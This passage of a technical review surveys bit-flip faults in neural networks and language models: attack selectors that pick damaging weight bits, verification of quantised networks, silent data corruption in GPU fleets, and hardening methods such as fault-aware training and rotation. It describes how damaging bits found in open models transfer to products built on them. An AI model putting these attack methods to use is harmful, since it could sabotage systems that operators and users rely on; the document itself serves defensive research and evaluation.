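RIFT lets a learning algorithm both add and remove bit flips. Khalil and colleagues tested it on three language models, flipping only the top bits of weights. RIFT reached 91.7% "coverage" in 187 hours with 847 test cases, whereas random injection reached 65.3% in 1,000 hours with about 120,000. Choosing weights by gradient alone reached 79.2% in 198 hours, so most of the time saved came from using gradients. The coverage figures can't be percentages of all the critical fault sets in the models, because nobody knows how many there are.

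RIFT's reward also differs from its stated goal. The reward is based on damage divided by the number of flips, so one flip that leaves accuracy at 40% (0.6 per flip) scores higher than two flips that reduce it to zero (0.5 per flip). If catastrophic failure is set at a threshold of 10% accuracy, only the two flips cause it.

### Five selectors compared

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared five bit selectors (methods for choosing which bits to flip) on the same models. They tested three language models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each language model is the backbone, the part that handles text, of three of the vision-language models.

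Two of the selectors, DNL and its variant 1P-DNL, use no real text, though 1P-DNL adds one pass on random input. The other three, GDF, AttentionBreaker and progressive bit search, used 16 passages of Wikipedia text. AttentionBreaker uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates. Each selector picked 64 bits in each language model. The researchers then flipped each bit individually in INT8, restoring the original weights between tests. For the vision-language models, they reused these selections, flipping the bit at the same position in the corresponding weight.

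They measured the relative accuracy drop, 1 − (accuracy with the flip / accuracy without it). The language models answered 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the vision-language models answered 300 open-ended questions about images. The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that cut accuracy by at least half, with a range where the three matched models differed.

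| Selector | Llama-2-7B | Its vision models | Gemma-2-2B | Its vision models | Mistral-7B | Its vision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| GDF | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |

No selector was best on every model. In Mistral, nearly all the bits AttentionBreaker chose were disastrous to flip, but it found none in Gemma, where only progressive bit search found seriously damaging bits. The comparison may understate how well progressive bit search works, because the method picks each bit assuming the earlier flips are still in place, whereas the comparison tested each flip alone.

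AttentionBreaker's single success on Llama is misleading, because 61 of its 64 flips raised perplexity from 8.43 to at least 1,000, leaving the model barely able to predict text. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses still scores about 25%. A fall from Llama's normal 47.1% to 25% is a relative drop of 47%, just short of the threshold. The image questions have no such floor, and all 64 flips exceeded the threshold on them. The difference between the two columns may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

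The damaging positions mostly transferred to the vision-language models, even though those models have somewhat different weights and their own scale factors. Anyone can download an open language model, search it for damaging bits, and apply the results to a product built on it. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that transferred flips cause relative drops of at least 50% "in the evaluated configurations". Their results support this for AttentionBreaker on the Llama- and Mistral-based models, but none of DNL's flips caused a drop that large on the Llama- or Gemma-based models.

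Some flips made a model give the same output repeatedly. Wang and colleagues measured the share of questions that received the most common output, counting only the first token for the language models. With AttentionBreaker's flips in the Llama-based vision-language models, one output accounted for more than half of the answers in 58 to 62 of 64 cases. That output was often a line break or the end-of-text marker, which an operator would notice quickly.

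Accuracy alone would not always reveal such a change. After at least 14 of the flips that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B, accuracy stayed within 10% of normal even though the model gave the same answer, usually "A", more than half the time. Some of this preference for "A" may have existed before the flip. In Mistral, at least 31 of the flips that the search chose halved accuracy without any one answer becoming dominant.

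### What a search can prove

The counts in the table are not failure rates, because the selectors picked the bits for their expected damage. However, each damaging flip gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage to its model. If a search finds one flip that lowers accuracy by 40 points, *D*₁ is at least 40 points on that test. Anyone can check this by repeating the flip, without knowing how the search worked.

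A search that finds no damaging bits doesn't put a comparable limit on how much damage other flips could do. In Gemma-2-2B, progressive bit search, one of five selectors Wang and colleagues used, found three bits that halved the model's accuracy. Without that selector, they would have tried 256 flips without lowering accuracy by even 10%, and might reasonably have concluded that single flips can't hurt the model much. A sixth selector might find worse bits.

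Failed searches still have some value. If several strong and quite different methods fail, a damaging bit is probably hard to find, and that matters when the attacker has limited time. But there is no equivalent of the rule of three for these searches, because the bits are not a random sample. The true worst case lies somewhere between the worst damage found so far and the lowest limit that someone has proved:

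worst damage found ≤ *D*ₖ ≤ proven upper limit.

More searching can only raise the left-hand side, but lowering the right-hand side requires a proof that covers every allowed fault, including untested ones.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

One kind of argument limits how far a disturbance can grow as it passes through the network. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, let every weight in a layer move by up to ε and ask how much the margin, the difference between two class scores, can change. For the last layer, the answer is at most

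2 × ε × (the sum of the activations entering the layer).

The limit includes a factor of 2 because one class score can fall while the other rises. If the limit is smaller than the top class's margin over every rival, no allowed disturbance can change the label.

In the cat example, the margin was 0.70. Suppose the activations entering the last layer add up to 50. The label is then safe if ε is below 0.70 / (2 × 50) = 0.007. Flipping the lowest bit of an INT8 weight with a scale of 0.004 moves the weight by 0.004, so such flips cannot change the label, even if they occur in every weight of the layer at once. Flipping the next bit moves a weight by 0.008, and the bound can no longer rule out a failure. For sign-bit flips, the bound allows the margin to change by 51.2, whereas flipping the sign bit of the one weight in the example changed it by only 2.048. The bound is far too pessimistic about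 a single flip because it lets every weight move.

The limit gets looser for faults in earlier layers because it includes a factor for each hidden layer between the faulty one and the last. Each layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one of its neurons (units that each compute one activation). If ten such layers each have a factor of 3, the limit is multiplied by 3^10, or about 59,000. It is still valid, but it may be far larger than any margin the network produces.

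### Verifying a quantised network

A tighter method considers only the values that flips can produce. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which tries to prove that a network keeps the right label for every input in a given region and every allowed flip. The region might contain one image and all images that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. This is stricter than *D*ₖ, which averages over the test inputs, because a failure on one input refutes the claim.

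BFAVerifier replaces a weight with a range that contains all its possible altered values, then calculates the range of outputs that could result. This avoids building every damaged network and verifying each one separately. If up to four bits of an 8-bit weight may flip, the weight has 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 possible altered values, so a network with 100,000 weights would need about 16 million separate verifications.

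The paper's small worked example has a 4-bit weight of −1, stored as 1111. Flipping one bit gives −2, −3, −5 or 7. The second class's score is the weight times a scale of 1/7 and an activation of 1, while the first class's score is 0. The method handles negative and positive values separately because a range that spans zero gives less precise results. The three negative values put the second score between −0.714 and −0.286, which is below 0, so a single calculation proves those flips harmless. The remaining value, 7, gives a score of 1 and changes the label.

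In a deeper network, the calculated output ranges are wider than the true ones, because each layer adds some imprecision. If the correct label scores highest throughout the calculated range, the weight is safe. If not, the result is "unknown", and BFAVerifier splits the range of weight values in half and tries again. It passes any weights it still can't clear to an exact solver, along with a description of the network as linear equations and yes-or-no choices. The solver either proves that no harmful flip exists or finds one, along with an input on which it does harm. This can be very slow, because the general problem is NP-complete, as Zhang and colleagues prove, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. The range calculation is much faster. For the 8-bit networks in one experiment, it took about 15 GPU hours, compared with 488 for checking each altered value separately.

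Zhang and colleagues ran BFAVerifier on networks that read handwritten digits and networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each test allowed flips in any one weight or bias and had a one-hour time limit. BFAVerifier reached an answer in all 2,160 tests on small digit networks. Zhang and colleagues write that it "successfully verifies the absence" of bit-flip attacks in all of these tests, but the answer was not always that the network was safe. In the 120 tests on 8-bit networks that used a single unaltered image and allowed one flip, BFAVerifier proved the network safe in 51 and found a harmful flip in the other 69.

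The aircraft networks did worse. In all 165 tests, the property held without faults. BFAVerifier proved that it still held under the allowed flips in only 14 tests, found a harmful fault in 133, and ran out of time in 18. Yet for every property tested, the range calculation alone had cleared at least 98% of the parameters on average, so a random campaign would probably have reported a low failure rate.

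The largest network that Zhang and colleagues verified in full has 129,900 parameters. Of its 360 tests, 296 produced a proof, 10 found a harmful flip and 54 timed out. They also ran the range calculation on networks with up to 6 million parameters, but checked only a random sample of the weights and biases in each layer. Such a check proves only that the sampled parameters are safe. An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 60,000 times larger than the largest network they verified in full.

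Verifying a network against faults in two parameters at once would be much harder, because a network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs. The proofs also hold only if the scale factors and the program code stay intact. On the chip Gongye and Fei tested, a network could pass verification and still fail after one bit flip in a scale factor.

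## Representativeness: whether an injected fault stands for a real one

A failure rate measured in simulation applies to a deployed system only if the injected faults match real ones in location, size and frequency.

Let *h*(*f*) be the probability that fault *f* makes the network fail. If a campaign injects each fault with probability *g*(*f*), and a real fault is *f* with probability *r*(*f*), then

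*p*(campaign) = Σ *g*(*f*) × *h*(*f*) and *p*(field) = Σ *r*(*f*) × *h*(*f*).

Testers who know *r* can correct for a mismatch by weighting each injection by *r*(*f*)/*g*(*f*). They can't do this for faults that the campaign never injects, because *g*(*f*) is then zero. Suppose 90% of real faults flip weight bits and cause a failure 1% of the time, while the other 10% hit control circuits and crash the machine half the time. The real failure rate per fault is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, but a campaign that only flips weight bits would estimate about 1%, however many it flips.

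### Physical causes and error-correcting memory

Real faults have several physical causes. A particle of radiation can flip a bit by depositing enough charge in a circuit. Such faults are transient and, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, comparatively rare at ground level. Manufacturing defects and ageing produce permanent faults, or intermittent ones that come and go with temperature and workload. A dip in the supply voltage can slow a signal enough to make a circuit store the wrong value. Main memory holds bits as charges arranged in rows, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb the bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers can cause some of these effects deliberately.

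Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that reveal when data have changed. The most common kind can repair one flipped bit and detect, but not repair, two. Three or more can go undetected. This kind of memory would detect the two-bit flips that Coalson and colleagues injected into the weights of video models, so those faults wouldn't be silent.

This memory also does not protect against errors that arise during computation or on unprotected communication paths. The most common injection, flipping a stored weight, therefore imitates a fault that data centres mostly catch, though small devices often lack this protection.

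### Instructions and circuits

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* distinguishes three levels of fault injection, each closer to the hardware than the last. Algorithm-level injection changes weights or activations. Instruction-level injection flips bits in the registers that a running GPU program uses. Microarchitecture-level injection simulates the chip's internal components. It is the most accurate of the three, but it can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU. Manufacturers also keep the designs of their newest chips secret, so these simulations often have to use older designs.

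Injecting faults at the instruction level exposes failures that changing weights can't produce, because a GPU register may hold a memory address rather than a number in the network's arithmetic. In the instruction-level study, a single flip caused a crash or a wrong output in roughly 15% to 30% of runs, depending on the model, and over 90% of the crashes came from illegal memory accesses. More than a quarter of flips in the lowest bit caused a crash, although flipping that bit in a weight is harmless. The researchers traced 200 silent corruptions and found that 22 came from wrong addresses. In one of these, the GPU computed a correct value but wrote it to the wrong place.

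Circuit simulation works at a lower level, that of individual logic gates. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million simulator-hours to study how circuit faults affect the results of a simulated data-centre GPU. It describes errors that flip several bits at once and that cluster in groups of threads the GPU executes together. Flipping single bits independently produces neither pattern.

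Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, simulated the multiplier of a small processor. They held one wire at 0 or 1, tabulated what the faulty multiplier would return for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, and used the table in place of ordinary multiplication in the convolutional layers of four image classifiers. They did this for 1,174 of the 3,216 possible faults.

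On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 19.0%. Most faults either did little damage or reduced the network to guessing. If every fault had either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it to the 10% expected from guessing, about 89% of faults would have reduced it to 10%.

One stuck wire does so much damage because the processor uses the same multiplier repeatedly. In a filter that sums 576 products, a wire that holds bit 12 of the product at 1 adds 4,096 to every positive product below 4,096. If half the products are in that range, the sum rises by about 1.18 million. By comparison, flipping the sign bit of one INT8 weight changes the sum by at most 16,384.

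Porsia and colleagues present their result as contradicting earlier work that found quantised networks robust. But much of that work flipped bits in weights or activations, and its findings may still be right for those faults, though they don't extend to a broken multiplier. The new result is also narrow, since an accelerator with thousands of multipliers would send only some of its products through the faulty one.

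### Software and hardware injection on the same networks

Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, compared software injection with faults in a working accelerator. They ran fourteen image classifiers on an AMD accelerator built in a reconfigurable chip, where a stored configuration determines the circuits. Flipping a configuration bit can rewire part of the accelerator until someone reloads the configuration. Such flips are the main way radiation causes malfunctions in these chips, and they can also imitate permanent defects.

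Each network received 5,000 hardware faults. In two further campaigns on an ordinary computer, the researchers flipped bits in weights and forced activation bits to 1. After each fault, the network classified 500 images. The table gives the average share of faults with each outcome.

| Worst effect of the fault | Hardware | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in any output | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
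| Only confidence scores changed | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of images misclassified | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of images misclassified | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Device crashed or stopped responding | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software campaigns tend to underestimate the impact of faults. But overall, about 50% of the weight faults injected in software caused a misclassification, compared with 12.5% of the hardware faults. The conclusion fits better if we count only faults that had some effect. Among those, 47% of the hardware faults caused more than a tenth of the images to be misclassified, and another 8% stopped the device. For weight faults, the figures were 25% and zero.

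The comparison is also confounded by number format. The accelerator used INT8, while the software campaigns used 32-bit floating point, in which flipping an exponent bit can make a value enormous. Many configuration bits also control nothing that the accelerator uses, which explains much of the 86%. An equal number of injections in each campaign doesn't mean that the faults are equally likely in service.

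Software injection missed the crashes. The effects of software faults also varied greatly from one network to another, while the hardware faults had a similar mix of effects on all fourteen. A designer who chose a network because it was robust in software injection tests might therefore gain little on this accelerator. Some of the similarity may come from the experimental design, though, because every network received the same set of hardware faults.

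### A physical disturbance

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) corrupted real memory with an electromagnetic pulse. They stored part of a network's weights in a small memory chip without error correction, applied one pulse, and loaded the resulting weights back into the network. The network then ran on a separate GPU, so the experiment covers damage to stored weights but not to calculations.

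They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 on 4,096 ImageNet images, with each network in four number formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point (FP32 and FP16) and 8-bit and 4-bit integer (INT8 and INT4). In both floating-point formats, the accuracy of the three ResNets fell close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, wherever the damage was. The table shows accuracy for the other cases that the paper breaks down by location.

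| Network and format | Undamaged | Damage near the front | In the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.77% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, INT8 | 72.58% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
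| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The abstract reports that the INT8 version of VGG-11 was around 70% accurate after an attack, but that is true only of damage in the middle of the network. Damage near the front ruined every network in every format. The networks also received different amounts of damage relative to their size. The chip held 4 MB at a time, which is a third of ResNet-18 in INT8 but only 1/32 of VGG-11, so VGG-11's better results don't show that large networks are inherently tougher. The comparison between formats is stronger, because INT8 did better even though the same 4 MB holds four times as many INT8 weights as FP32 weights.

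In a test with random data, the pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes at the most sensitive spot. The errors formed a repeating pattern, mostly in the first half of the memory, rather than single flips scattered at random. The pattern stayed the same over several days and after the chip was switched off and on. Many of the damaged bytes became 11111111 or 11111110.

Breier and colleagues attribute the advantage of the integer formats to their limited range. The byte values suggest another reason. In a 32-bit float, four bytes of 11111110 make a weight of about −1.7 × 10^38, and four of 11111111 make NaN. As signed 8-bit integers, the same bytes are −2 and −1, so the pulse sets the weight close to zero. A disturbance that wrote 10000000 instead would set each weight to −128, the most extreme value in the format. How well INT8 withstands a physical fault may therefore depend on which bits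 the fault tends to set, and a bit error rate doesn't include that information.

### Defective chips in large fleets

Silent data corruption is rare on any one GPU, but companies that train large language models on large clusters meet it regularly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure amounts to one interruption per 144,000 GPU-days, or almost 400 years for a single GPU.

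The most detailed operator's report is ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's training clusters. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases. Another quarter appeared within two months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. Its temperature, clock speed and count of memory errors did not predict the errors.

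Unlike random bit flips, these faults recur on the same device and depend on the data. One GPU multiplied matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When the engineers replayed the workloads that had exposed the faults, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Some errors were huge, while one GPU's errors stayed below 0.001.

The first error appeared in matrix multiplication on only four of the 23 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues tested those four in several number formats, and all four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16. The faults were in FP32 or FP64 calculations, and on two GPUs also in INT8 and another format. This matters for earlier injection studies. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into BF16 matrix multiplication, because it takes up so much of the running time. Four GPUs are too few to show that faults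 in BF16 matrix multiplication are rare, but a unit's share of running time is evidently a poor guide to where defects occur.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They checked matrix multiplications for errors, mostly without success, which Altenbernd and colleagues take as a sign that the faults lay elsewhere. Training on faulty machines makes the faults realistic, but the experimenter can't choose where or when they occur. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrainSDC* that this approach also doesn't separate the individual computations inside a layer.

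A real fault's frequency is the hardest property to match. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their injection rates as stress tests, well above the rates that operators report. But a fleet average may be the wrong comparison, because it combines thousands of healthy GPUs with a few that fail constantly. A high rate may be realistic for a job that includes one of the bad GPUs.

### What fleet data cannot show

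Fleet data cover only the corruption that someone noticed. Meta's six events were interruptions, so they wouldn't include a wrong value that left the job running. The web page *Silent data corruption* notes that Google hasn't said exactly how it detects silent corruption, or whether it catches only errors in high-order bits. If it catches only those, its published frequency leaves out the small errors that are most likely to go unnoticed.

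Testing more often would only partly help. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that fails just after a test could corrupt data for almost two months. At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed over 60% of the GPUs that engineers later confirmed as defective. If such tests found ten bad GPUs, there would be at least 25 in total. The true total may be higher, because the 60% excludes GPUs whose faults nobody has discovered.

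ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a vendor's summary of Meta's work, reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays. It doesn't give a time period for either figure, so a tester can't convert them into faults per hour or a bit error rate.

### Unrealistic faults as an upper bound

Testers often inject faults that are larger or more frequent than real ones. Xia and colleagues, for example, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values at 1% of training steps. A common defence is that a system that survives exaggerated faults will also survive milder real ones, so the test gives an upper bound on the harm.

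For worst-case claims, the argument is sound if the test covers every real fault. A proof that no single flipped weight bit changes a label also covers a flip caused by radiation. For failure rates, the injected faults must do at least as much harm on average as the real ones, which is plausible when only the frequency is exaggerated. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped the same bit at different rates while training a 60-million-parameter model. The loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault at one step in 1,000. It rose to 4.33 at one step in 100, 4.77 at one in ten and 7.38 at every step. In this experiment, the loss at a high fault rate was an upper bound on the loss from the same fault at lower rates.

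In the AMD comparison, software injection would have given a safe upper bound on misclassifications per fault, but not on crashes. Weight faults caused misclassifications four times as often as hardware faults did. However, software injection produced no crashes, while the real accelerator stopped in 1.12% of cases. Flipping more weights wouldn't have helped, because software injection didn't test the part that failed.

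Even when a tester injects faults into the right calculation, they may not represent real faults, which can be correlated. A stuck wire in a shared multiplier can corrupt half of the products, all in the same direction, while a campaign that looks severe might corrupt only one in a thousand. Because the wire's errors share a direction, they don't partly cancel when a layer adds them up, as independent errors would.

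A larger fault can also do less harm than a smaller one. Many training programs limit the overall size of the gradient before they update the weights. If a fault makes that size infinite, the limit reduces every gradient to zero and the program effectively skips the batch. A smaller, finite error can pass through and push the weights in the wrong direction. Similarly, Xia and colleagues found that faults in the parts of a language model that determine which words it attends to barely disturbed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Faults in several other parts caused bigger disturbances that faded.

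Adding more faults per run can also hide silent errors. In the instruction-level study, crashes and wrong outputs together rose to over 75% of runs as the number of flips grew from one to eight, but crashes accounted for most of the increase. A run that crashes early can't go on to produce a wrong output, so the rate of silent errors with eight flips is not a reliable upper bound on the rate with one.

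## Fault tolerance: hardening networks by training and design

A network is fault-tolerant if it keeps giving acceptable outputs when faults from a stated fault model corrupt its internal values. Developers can inject faults to build this tolerance as well as to measure it. Injecting faults during training favours weights that still work when some of them are wrong. Other methods harden a trained network or repair one after a fault.

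### Training on injected faults

Ordinary training searches for weights *w* that give a low average loss over the training examples. Fault-aware training also averages over faults:

minimise over *w* the average of *L*(*f*(*w*), *x*, *y*) over examples (*x*, *y*) and random faults *f*.

*L* is the loss, *x* an input, *y* its correct output and *f*(*w*) the weights after fault *f* has damaged them. The developer chooses the distribution of faults, such as independent bit flips at a fixed bit error rate.

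For INT8 weights, the training program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. At each step, it rounds this copy to integers, flips a new random set of bits and converts the integers back to floating-point numbers. It runs a batch of examples through the damaged network and computes the loss and its gradients. It then uses these gradients to adjust the undamaged copy and discards the damaged weights. Rounding and bit flips have no useful gradient, so the program treats the changes they cause as fixed amounts added to the weights.

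In the cat classifier, flipping the sign bit of the weight of 0.02 changes it to −0.492 and raises the loss from 0.403 to 1.579. The gradient with respect to the cat score goes from −0.332 to −0.794, so a training step with this fault moves the weights that feed this score more than twice as far as an ordinary step. The flipped weight multiplies an activation of 4.0. Without the fault, the gradient with respect to that activation through this weight is −0.332 × 0.02 = −0.007, so an ordinary step would barely change the activation. With the fault, the gradient is −0.794 × −0.492 = +0.39, so the step lowers the activation. Over many steps with different faults, training can therefore widen margins and shrink the activations that amplify damage.

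Training against the worst fault replaces the average over faults with a maximum:

minimise over *w* the average over examples of the largest *L*(*F*(*w*), *x*, *y*) that any set *F* of at most *k* bit flips can cause.

Rare but severe faults hardly affect the average loss, but they can determine the worst-case loss. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so the program searches for damaging bit flips at each training step and trains on the worst it finds. This requires extra passes through the network, and the result depends on how good the search is.

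### Bit errors in low-voltage memory

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, developed both kinds of training for image classifiers on energy-saving chips. Lowering the supply voltage of a chip's memory saves energy, but below a certain voltage the bit error rate rises exponentially. Error-correcting memory that repairs one bit per word can't fix all of these errors, because at a bit error rate of 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two.

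One defence against random errors combines fault-aware training with a more robust quantisation scheme and a limit on the size of the weights. On the CIFAR-10 image set, it allowed energy savings of roughly 20% with 8-bit weights, with test error rising by less than 0.8 percentage points. With 4-bit weights, the savings were roughly 30% and test error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

One search for damaging bit flips follows the gradient towards a higher loss, with a budget for the total number of flips and at most one flip per weight. With up to 320 flips, it raised the test error in image classification above 90%, which is no better than guessing. Training against the same kind of search reduced the error to 26.22%. Training on random errors with limited weights also protected surprisingly well against chosen flips, though not as well as training on chosen flips.

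### Limits on weights and activations

Stutz and colleagues limit weights by weight clipping, which moves any weight outside a range such as −0.1 to 0.1 to the nearest end of the range during training. For INT8 weights with a maximum of 0.1, a sign-bit flip changes a weight by about 0.1, compared with 0.512 in the cat example. This smaller error would not help if all the useful signals shrank by the same factor. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to redundancy, because a network without large weights has to spread its evidence over many small ones.

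Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, instead limit each weight when the network reads it from memory. The memory holds a number *v*, but the network computes with tanh(*v*), which always lies between −1 and 1. If a bit flip turns a stored 0.02 into 6.8 × 10^36, the network computes with 1, which is still 50 times the original weight but no longer causes an overflow.

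They adapted a trained ResNet-18 to this change by training it for five more passes through the ImageNet training data. The table shows its accuracy before and after random bit flips at a bit error rate of 10^−5.

| Format | No limit, no faults | Tanh, no faults | No limit, faults | Tanh, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 69.76% | 70.33% | 0.10% | 67.26% |
| FP16 | 69.75% | 70.31% | 0.10% | 67.48% |
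| 8-bit fixed point | 66.87% | 67.05% | 48.04% | 62.58% |

ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so the FP32 version received around 3,700 flips, more than 100 of them in top exponent bits. This explains why the unprotected network did no better than guessing and why the limit helped most in the floating-point formats. The limit doesn't protect against every exponent-bit flip, because flipping the top exponent bit of a stored FP32 value between 1 and 2 produces NaN, and the tanh of NaN is still NaN.

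The main runtime overhead is computing tanh for every weight as the network reads it. A program could compute these values once and store them, but a later fault in a stored value would then bypass the limit.

Developers can also limit activations, commonly by setting any activation above a threshold to zero, on the assumption that a fault caused it. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh point out that the computation this requires grows with the number of inputs, since every input produces new activations. The method also misses errors of ordinary size. In the cat example, the damaged weight contributes −1.968 to a score, which no reasonable threshold would catch.

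### Rotating weight matrices

In OPT-125M, the single flips behind the traced collapses all hit weights that multiply one unusually large activation. The method in *Rotated Robustness* spreads such activations out, and it needs no retraining. Let *X* be the activations entering a layer, *W* its weights and *Q* an orthogonal matrix, which means that *Q* times its transpose *Q*ᵀ gives the identity matrix. Then

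*XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*).

The developer stores *Q*ᵀ*W* in place of *W*, and the running model multiplies the activations by *Q*, which leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding. For two activations, the basic operation turns (*a*, *b*) into ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2), so (6, 0) becomes about (4.24, 4.24). After nine rounds, an activation of 6 is spread over 512 positions, with about 0.27 in each. A flipped weight then multiplies 0.27 from this channel instead of 6, which cuts the damage by a factor of about 23. Other channels also contribute to each position, and their contributions can add up, so the method doesn't guarantee a limit on the total.

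To save computation, the method measures each channel's peak activation on sample text and mixes the channels with the most extreme peaks most thoroughly. The paper tested this choice by assigning the same amount of mixing to channels at random. After 100 flips chosen by progressive bit search, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 when the mixing was based on the peaks and about 181,000 when it was random. This is good evidence that large activations make the flips so harmful.

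On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, the rotation increased the time to process a prompt by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to generate a token by 0.5% to 9.8%. Storage grew by less than 0.6%. QuaRot, an existing rotation designed to make models easier to quantise, prevented failures in the random trials equally well but increased prompt-processing time by 13.9% to 68.2%. Much of the protection therefore comes from rotation in general, and ranking the channels reduces the added processing time.

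### Redundancy and repair

Storing every bit three times and taking a majority vote would correct any single flip, but it would triple the memory. Selective redundancy protects only the parts that matter most. For example, storing two extra copies of just the top exponent bit of each BF16 weight adds 12.5% to the memory. An attacker would then need to flip two copies of that bit instead of one. If each copy flips independently with probability *p*, the vote is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about 3 × 10^−10 for *p* = 10^−5.

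Developers can also protect selected weights, choosing them by size, by gradient or by relevance scores from methods for explaining networks. Forget and Rewire finds connections that contribute little and uses them to share the work of important ones. In the random trials in *Rotated Robustness*, models protected this way never failed, but they took 2.5 to 8.6 times as long to read a prompt. These timings come from a new GPU implementation, and a better-optimised one might be faster.

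Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, repair a language model after the damage has occurred. Such a model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running list of numbers *h*:

new *h* = *h* + α × *F*(*h*).

*F*(*h*) is the block's output and α is normally 1. BitFlipScope varies α between 0.6 and 1.4, one block at a time, and adds up how much the loss changes on a set of questions. Amplifying a damaged block makes the loss rise sharply, and weakening it makes the loss fall. If a block's total is far outside the usual range, BitFlipScope sets that block's α to zero, which removes its contribution.

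Karamat and colleagues flipped a single critical bit in each of four blocks in two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. BitFlipScope found the block with the flipped bit every time. In the smaller model, a flip lowered MMLU accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and removing the block raised it to 51%. In the larger model, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%.

Karamat and colleagues describe this as recovering 82.7% and 80.0% of the lost accuracy. But the damaged models scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU, presumably because they often failed to give a valid answer. The repair restored about 70% of the models' accuracy above that level. It also cannot correct answers the model gave before the repair, and a subtler fault might be harder to detect.

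BitFlipScope can do better with a clean copy of the model. It compares the internal values of the clean and faulty models to find the block and layer where they diverge, uses checksums to narrow the search, and replaces the wrong weights. This restored full accuracy in every test. An operator with a clean copy could also reload the entire model, so BitFlipScope's advantage is that it reads and moves less data.

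### Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

Most of these methods aim to withstand occasional faults. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, instead trained language models for chips that would run at such a low voltage that they constantly make arithmetic errors. The chip would detect an error by also doing the calculation with remainders. For example, 7 × 8 = 56, and the remainders after division by 3 are 1, 2 and 2. Since 1 × 2 = 2, the result passes the check. If a fault turned 56 into 57, the remainder would be 0 and the check would fail.

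A layer computes each output by adding many products. The proposed chip checks the sum after every four products and discards those four if it finds an error. McCourt and colleagues simulated this by setting each block of four elements to zero with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.1, a sum of 512 products loses about 13 of its 128 blocks. They used 17 values of *p* from 0 to 0.2 and drew new faults for every sequence of text.

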